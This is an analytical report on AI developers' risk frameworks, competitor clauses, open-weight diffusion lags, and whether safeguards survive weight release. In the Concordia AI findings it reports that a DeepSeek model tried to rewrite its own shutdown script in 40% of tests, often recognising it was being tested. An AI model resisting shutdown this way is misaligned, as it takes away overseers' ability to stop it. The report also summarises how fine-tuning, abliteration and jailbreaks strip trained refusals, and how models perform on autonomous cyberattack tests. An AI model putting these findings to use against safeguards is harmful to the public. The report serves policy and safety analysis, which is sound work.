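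The newer document has no clause on competitors. If the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment. An adjustment made under the 2025 clause would still have to keep the remaining risk acceptable. A rival's bad behaviour alone would be a weak argument that it does, since a rival's release doesn't lower the absolute risk of OpenAI's own model.

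### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Other large developers' frameworks also include comparisons with competitors, but less conspicuously. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless everyone uses them. It said the company's own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require the company to announce a change or stay ahead of the weakest competitor. Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework that September and said it applies mitigations both before and after a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

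Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed. A capability that several models share is no longer unique, so a model could stop meeting this definition without Meta deciding to lower its standards. Microsoft's framework of the same month was more explicit about what to compare a model with. Its assessors considered how much a model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models.

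A moving threshold of this kind can let a company relax its safeguards, as a competitor clause does, but with much less publicity. OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards under the marginal-risk clause, while a company with a moving threshold can just report that the model doesn't reach the level at which stronger safeguards apply. Readers would need to know what the assessors compared the model with to notice that the threshold had moved.

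Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether any company has used a competitor's conduct as grounds for lowering its safeguards. OpenAI would make a public statement if it formally used its clause, but a company that only became more lenient in judging what is sufficient might not. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation behind its rewrite, in which one developer pauses to build protections while others go ahead without them, had "not yet arisen".

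### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. An open-weight developer's main decision comes before release, so DeepSeek approves a model's online service and the release of its weights separately. A model that qualifies for online service doesn't automatically qualify for weight release.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek compares a model with both the strongest open-weight model and the leading frontier models. It makes these comparisons separately in four risk domains: cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Overall ranking doesn't count, so a model that is mediocre at most things but exceptional at finding software flaws would be in a high tier for cyberattack.

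The tiers work as follows:

- **L1** is for a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the domain. DeepSeek may offer it online and release its weights under standard procedures.
- **L2** is for a model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model is to its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable. Before releasing the weights it must also put safeguards in place, test the model without the filters of its online service, consider a staged release, and get the approval of its ethics committee.
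- **L3** is for a model that equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release the weights only if its analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and it must record that margin internally. The committee must approve this too.

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. The site also reports that Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Testing without filters matters because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them.

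*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the policy, adds that in L2 DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. That favours careful selection of training data and refusals trained into the model over filters that run on DeepSeek's servers. For each danger, the company also records the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The cumulative figure could show a rise that release-by-release comparisons hide, but this would help only if DeepSeek acts on it.

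Because both comparisons change, a model can drop from one tier to the next even if DeepSeek doesn't modify it. In a hypothetical example, DeepSeek trains a model that scores 70 on a test of cyberattack skills and doesn't release the weights.

| Month | DeepSeek's model | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 55 | 70 | L3 |
| April | 70 | 62 | 80 | L2 |
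| August | 70 | 74 | 88 | L1 |

In January DeepSeek needs a documented safety margin to release the weights. By August the model qualifies for standard procedures in this domain, though its ability to attack computers hasn't changed. To release the weights under standard procedures, DeepSeek would have to wait until all four domains reached L1, which could be much later than August if the model were unusually strong in virology. Of the company rules described here, this one comes closest to a timetable for relaxing restrictions as a model ages. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* notes that the tiers apply to unreleased models, so they affect only when people may first download a model.

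The move from L3 to L2 seems reasonably safe, since DeepSeek still has to compare the model with its red lines. The move to L1 worries me more than the policy's careful wording suggests it should.

 

At that point, the comparison with another open-weight model replaces the red-line analysis. If the strongest open-weight model is itself past a red line, a slightly weaker one may be past it too and still qualify for standard procedures. DeepSeek's general rule that it won't release a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable would still apply. DeepSeek's own releases can also change which model is used for comparison. Once it publishes the weights of an L2 model that beats every other open-weight model in a domain, its next model only has to be slightly weaker in that domain to count as L1.

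### Legal definitions that age and definitions that don't

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can therefore meet this definition at release but not two years later, because the most advanced models have become more capable.

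The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. This total never falls, so the presumption still applies when the model is far behind the frontier. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, and a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding it.

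The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk by its own decision. The provider may ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider could plausibly cite the arrival of much stronger models as a new reason. The Commission would weigh it against criteria including the model's capabilities, the computing power used in training, and the number of businesses and people using it. An old model with millions of users might therefore keep its designation even if it is far behind the frontier.

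As OpenAI applies the EU's code of practice, older models already get lighter routine reassessment. The company decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. It will update a report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, covers every publicly available model.

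California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a frontier model only by the amount of computation used to train it, including later fine-tuning. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A model above it remains a frontier model in law even when better models can run on home computers. From 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

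These definitions determine which developers and models the law covers, but specify little about how strong the safeguards must be. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. A developer could therefore include a competitor clause in its framework, or amend the framework to weaken a safeguard, but it would have to explain the amendment publicly.

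The California law's definition of catastrophic risk bears on marginal risk. It excludes dangers from information a model provides if people can already get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a broad class of general-purpose AI models). A developer can therefore discount information found in textbooks or on ordinary websites, but can't use this exclusion to discount information available from a rival's AI model.

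### Who may relax what

| Who decides | What they may relax | Trigger | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and chemical safeguards | The details, but not the overall strength | No competitor trigger | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report |
| Anthropic, decisions relying on marginal risk | No specific safeguard named | High industry-wide risk, with rivals' models as part of the justification | Board and trust as well, if the argument plays a major role |
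| Anthropic, "highly capable" models | The duty to delay until it can show that risk is contained | Loss of a significant lead | No separate approval named |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Safeguards in one area of capability | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, plus the three conditions | Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees |
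| DeepSeek | Conditions for releasing weights | The model falls behind the best closed model, then the best open-weight one | Ethics committee for L2 and L3, standard procedures for L1 |
| European Commission | A model's designation as a systemic risk | A provider's request with new reasons, after at least six months | The Commission |
| California | The legal definition of a frontier model | A change in the law, which a state agency may recommend | The legislature |

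## How soon do comparable models spread?

OpenAI's competitor clause and DeepSeek's tiers both depend on what other developers' models can do. The diffusion lag gives a rough idea of when a downloadable model will match an older one. Estimates of the lag from October 2025 to December 2026 range from about three to ten months, and much of that variation comes from differences in how people measure it.

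### How to measure a lag

Analysts usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a test, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for 23 open-weight models that each set a record among open-weight models, using scores from Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level in March, 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

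So GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months and 9 points behind. The lag in months is how old a closed model is by the time a downloadable model matches it, while the gap in points measures how much more the best closed model can do now. If Anthropic had released a model scoring 70 the next day, the gap in points would have doubled, but GLM-5.2 would still have matched a model from March.

The measured lag between frontier and open-weight models also depends on the date of measurement. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows until a better one replaces it. If each new open-weight model arrives *L* months behind the frontier and the next one follows *I* months later, the average lag over all days is *L* + *I*/2. For example, a four-month lag at release with six months between releases gives an average lag of seven months.

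The measured lag also depends on the starting point. Suppose closed model A scores 50 in January, closed model B scores 60 in April, and an open-weight model scores 50 in May. The lag is four months if counted from January, when a closed model first reached 50, and one month if counted from April, when the best closed score rose above 50. Both are reasonable measures of how far open-weight models trail the frontier, but the developer of A needs the first because no open-weight model matched A for four months.

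All of these figures measure how long ago frontier models reached the level that open-weight models have reached today. A developer planning ahead wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match the model it is releasing now. The two lags are the same only if the pace of catching up doesn't change.

### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The difference is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the first figure averages almost three years and the second only five months.

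For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the estimates. This generous rule gave a lag of four months. The lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's. The six-month figure seems better for decisions about safeguards, because a developer relying on the generous rule could be acting on a match that probably doesn't exist.

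In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Most of these models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. If it still holds, a well-equipped group gets an older model's general abilities several months before an amateur with a home computer does.

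### Estimates for cyberattack and biology

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber ability with 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. It also uses simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the networks. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

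AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It is also unsure whether models stall on the networks because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long job. Either weakness would hinder someone who wants a model to run a whole attack unaided, so the longer lag may be more relevant in that case.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber ability similar to that of a closed model from February and its overall ability similar to that of one from December. Analysts who measured this one model therefore reached quite different answers:

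| What GLM-5.2 did | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

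Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's separate cyber index in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch measured the lag to October, but Z.ai had released the weights in late August, and measuring to that date gives a lag of roughly four to six months. Epoch and AISI therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

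No comparable estimate seems to exist for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came close to the company's best closed model on a biology test, which suggests the gap can be small. But one score from a developer that trained both models isn't enough to estimate a lag in months. Applying the cyber figure to biology would be a guess, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. Lags vary by skill. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months, for example, on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

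### Why the figures disagree

Training a model on a public test, or on very similar practice tasks, can raise its score more than its ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Training to the test may not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench, because the two tests also differ in difficulty, and strong models tend to get similar high scores on an easy test.

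A 2026 comparison found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The private figure may be a little too high because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score.

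Even a carefully chosen set of benchmarks can mislead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran their own selection of benchmarks for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly because benchmarks don't represent real tasks well.

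Closed developers also hold back some of their best models. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results, so Epoch warns that it may underestimate the lag. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026 and released a model of that class to the public in June, so an analyst who ignores limited releases starts measuring the lag two months late.

The same problems make it hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of models that work as agents. But the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. Three eras are few data points, and Cloutier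 and colleagues chose the models and tests that define each one. They also observe that the gap moves in cycles, which may be more useful. A closed developer finds a new method and moves ahead, and then others work out how it was done. An average lag could therefore underestimate how long others will take to match the first model of a new kind, whose dangers are also the least understood.

### Did anyone match Claude Mythos Preview on time?

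We can test the cyber estimates against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without help. If AISI's estimate of four to seven months is right, an open-weight model should match it between August and November. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months would put the match in October or November.

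Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived in August. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how powerful an attack it can build. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai and CAISI probably ran the test somewhat differently, but the set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large jump from GLM-5.2. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

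Broader tests are less favourable to GLM-5.3. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leaders. On Epoch's cyber index in October, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GLM-5.3 scored 160. Some of those scores rest on only a few tests, so a five-point difference may not be meaningful.

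The four-month prediction was therefore about right for writing exploits but too early for cyber ability as a whole. After six months, the open-weight model was close but probably still behind. The seven-month date fell in November, after these tests. A developer that had decided in April to drop every cyber restriction in August would have had reasonable grounds for dropping only some of them. The predicted lag was accurate enough for deciding when to run a new test.

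### The moving frontier on AISI's networks

While open-weight models were catching up with Mythos Preview, the best closed models were pulling ahead of both. AISI's tests on simulated networks show when this happened. The Last Ones simulates a small company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest network.

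| Result reported in 2026 | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | First model to complete The Last Ones |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Reached step 17 on average and completed 1 run in 10 |
| July | The two most reliable closed models | Completed 6 and 7 runs in 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | Took over Zero Energy in every completed run |

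The July figures for Kimi K3 and the closed models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The lag on The Last Ones is three months if measured from first success to first success, but Kimi K3 hadn't caught up if the standard is equal reliability.

Reliability matters less if the attacker can try again. If each run has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. Someone running a downloaded model can make those ten attempts, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

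The December result has similar limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the Zero Energy network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the network was hardened and had no planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on it. Closed frontier models went from a first success on a weakly defended network to repeated success on a hardened one in about eight months.

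### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of METR's tasks involve software. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve *L* months behind, the frontier's time horizon is 2^(*L*/3.6) times theirs.

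| Lag | Frontier's advantage if horizons double every 7 months | Frontier's advantage if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months covers a larger difference in ability. Even when ability doubles at a steady rate, the gap measured in hours grows. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A model four months behind on the same curve would manage about 12.5 hours, which is 14.5 hours less. After one more doubling, the figures would be 54 and 25 hours, and the same four-month lag would be a gap of 29 hours.

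New frontier models still call for caution even if open models are only four months behind, because that figure describes models that are already four months old. A newly released model gives attackers more help that they can't get elsewhere than its predecessor did at the same age, so its restrictions matter more.

### What could change the lag

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is one way to shorten the lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, closed developers have some control over the lag. A limited release should delay a copy, because people can't collect a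 model's answers until they can use it. Filters that look for people harvesting answers, like those on Fable 5, should also delay it.

Chip controls, however, may slow the spread. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are all Chinese, and US export rules limit their access to advanced AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A chip shortage could lengthen the time between major releases. In the earlier formula, lengthening that time from six months to twelve raises the average lag from seven months to ten, even if each new model is just as close to the frontier when released.

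However, followers seem to need far less computing power than leaders. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, and less than six months after GPT-5 it scored only two points lower on the general index. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but the ratio would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion. Chip controls may do more to limit how many models a developer can train and serve than to stop it from matching last year's frontier.

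Open-weight developers can also lengthen the lag by withholding their best models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety evaluations with selected security partners and then released the weights. Two weeks adds little to a lag of several months, but DeepSeek's release tiers could impose longer delays.

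Meta and Alibaba, which built their AI reputations partly on downloadable models, have gone further by offering some models only through their own services. In spring 2026, they did this with Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's general index, five points above the best open-weight model that week and level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. If Meta had published the weights, the lag would have immediately shrunk to about two months. One company's release decision can therefore change the lag more than most disagreements over how to measure it do.

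## Do safeguards survive once a model's weights are public?

Most safeguards don't last once a model's weights can be downloaded. The main exception is when the model never learned the dangerous material, which researchers have so far shown only in fairly small models. If safeguards did last, an open-weight model could match an older closed model on a test of hacking or virology and still be no use to an attacker, because it would refuse to help. Its release would then matter little more than that of another closed model with safeguards.

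### What a download leaves behind

Someone who downloads a model's weights leaves the developer's filters behind but still gets any refusals trained into the model.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) indicates how much the filters contribute. In the shutdown test mentioned earlier, the DeepSeek model rewrote the script 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. When testers attacked the safeguards, guardrails raised the model's safety score by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk, with the largest gain in biology.

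DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia ran it and DeepSeek could not change the findings. A bigger problem is that the model often recognized it was being tested, and Concordia reports that this was common in shutdown tests. The 40% figure may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

The shutdown result concerns loss of control, so it matters even without an attacker. A firm that downloads the model for legitimate work gets it without guardrails unless it builds its own. For misuse, even the figures measured without guardrails probably understate the risk, because Concordia removed the filters but left the trained refusals in place, and an attacker who has the weights can remove those too.

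### Removing trained refusals

Researchers knew early on that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, could remove trained refusals. In 2023 Yang and colleagues described "the ease of subverting safely-aligned language models" this way. Other work from 2023 and 2024 found that a few harmful examples could be enough, and that even harmless fine-tuning, such as a firm adapting a model to its own documents, could weaken refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a defence called TAR in 2024, but Qi and colleagues found that year that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the defences available by then and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights.

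OpenAI tried removing gpt-oss-120b's safeguards before it published the model's weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first retrained the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general ability. Next, they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

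The biology results show that testing only the released model can be very misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It did slightly better than a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the four in-house biology tests and worse on the other three. In cybersecurity the retraining achieved very little. The released model had no refusals to remove on the hacking tests, and without hints every version failed completely on the simulated networks.

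According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either domain. This conclusion was part of the case for releasing gpt-oss. The model passed because of its limited abilities and not its refusals, so a much stronger model with the same refusals would have failed.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they retrained gpt-oss but tested the rival open-weight models without retraining them, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the rivals. A developer checking whether an open-weight model now matches its own older closed model could make the same mistake. It might test the open-weight model as released, see a score of zero, and conclude that attackers have no alternative to the closed model.

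Tests on one 2025 model can't show whether another developer's refusals would hold up better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, and searched for the most effective settings in each case. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack.

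Those models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In a less thorough test of two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the scores reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size doesn't seem to protect refusals. None of the defences held against full-strength attacks. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 on one model, but even before any tampering the defended model got only about 18% on the general test, against roughly 45% for the undefended version. These scores show that refusals offer little protection once someone can change the weights, though they don't show whether the harmful answers would work in practice.

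Attackers can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards without retraining it. In November 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Moonshot model that Raschka ranked as the best open-weight one. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, and to as many as 99.4% once the researchers had got around its refusals.

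### Ready-made versions without refusals

Many attackers couldn't retrain a model themselves, but they can download one that someone else has already retrained. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Until November 2025, people published about 89 new originals a month. Then someone released a tool that automates the process, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

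The copies also make the models very hard to withdraw, because versions remain under other accounts and on other sites after a site deletes the original. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around such models and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve honest or harmful purposes. The counts have some weaknesses because an AI model did the sorting, several entries can contain the same weights, and a published application may have no users.

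In the earlier formula for the risk of relaxing safeguards, *a* is the share of attackers who already know of a comparable unguarded model and can run it. Ready-made versions raise *a* because people no longer need the skill to remove refusals. But they raise it less than the totals suggest, because about 41% of the entries are for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop but are far less capable than a recent frontier model. It is much harder for an amateur to find an unguarded model that can replace last year's best closed model than to find one that won't refuse.

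Stripping a model's safeguards can also change it in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested the side effects of *abliteration*, a common technique for removing refusals, on models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. After abliteration, the Gemma model made optimistic bets 12.2 percentage points more often, and the Qwen model 7.4 points more often. One model became less confident and the other more confident. The original model's test results may therefore not carry over to the stripped version.

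### Models that never learned the material

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them. Developers can instead try to prevent the model from learning it, by removing dangerous documents from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strongest filter searched for terms linked to biological threats and discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They then asked the models questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless on its own.

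The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the missing topics when retrained on scientific papers about them for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). This made filtering more than ten times as durable as the best defences added after training.

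In absolute terms, this isn't much protection. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip. An attacker who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text to train on would be harder. The harmless papers they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect and require more expertise to judge.

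The defence failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, which filtered models could use about as well as unfiltered ones. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what its developer filtered out. A second defence, which disrupts the way a model processes harmful text, stopped models from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. That is a fair point about experts, but a novice may need the model to explain the passage.

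Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering can be improved, but they used even smaller models and ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text after the most precise kind of filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much as after filtering that removes whole documents. Larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover from either filtering or unlearning, which suggests that both would hold up worse in models hundreds of times this size.

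*DETER* (2026) went further by training models of up to about 1 billion parameters to be worse at the target subject while they learned everything else. This made their ability in that subject harder to restore, and it worked best when combined with filtering. The paper does not claim that the result extends to larger models or to hazardous abilities.

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI screened the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without this reduction. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge.

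Hacking may be the hardest skill to keep a model from learning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and much less well for general tendencies. Hacking also depends heavily on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to be good at. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. But Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the model as built on the earlier Kimi K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, whatever K3 learned about hacking in its original training may still be there. K3 is also an open-weight model, so people who want its hacking skills can use it instead of the new version.

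### Which models count as comparable

These results support judging an open-weight alternative as if it had no safeguards, provided the developer checks that the model keeps its abilities once its refusals are removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* already treats testing after hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release, and DeepSeek now tests its models without external guardrails before publishing the weights.

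An open-weight model that never learned the dangerous virology material isn't comparable in that domain to an older model that did, however well it does elsewhere, so its release gives the older model's developer no reason to relax safeguards. Before concluding that the open model can't do this work, the developer would want evidence that the ability stays missing after serious retraining and when the model can look things up. None of the filtering studies tested this on a model anywhere near the frontier.

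A closed rival with good safeguards doesn't justify relaxing a model's own safeguards either, because attackers mostly can't use the rival's abilities. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards on model A and an independent 5% chance with an equally capable rival. An attacker who tries both has a little under a 10% chance of getting help from at least one. If A's developer removes its safeguards because "others can do the same", that chance rises to 100%.

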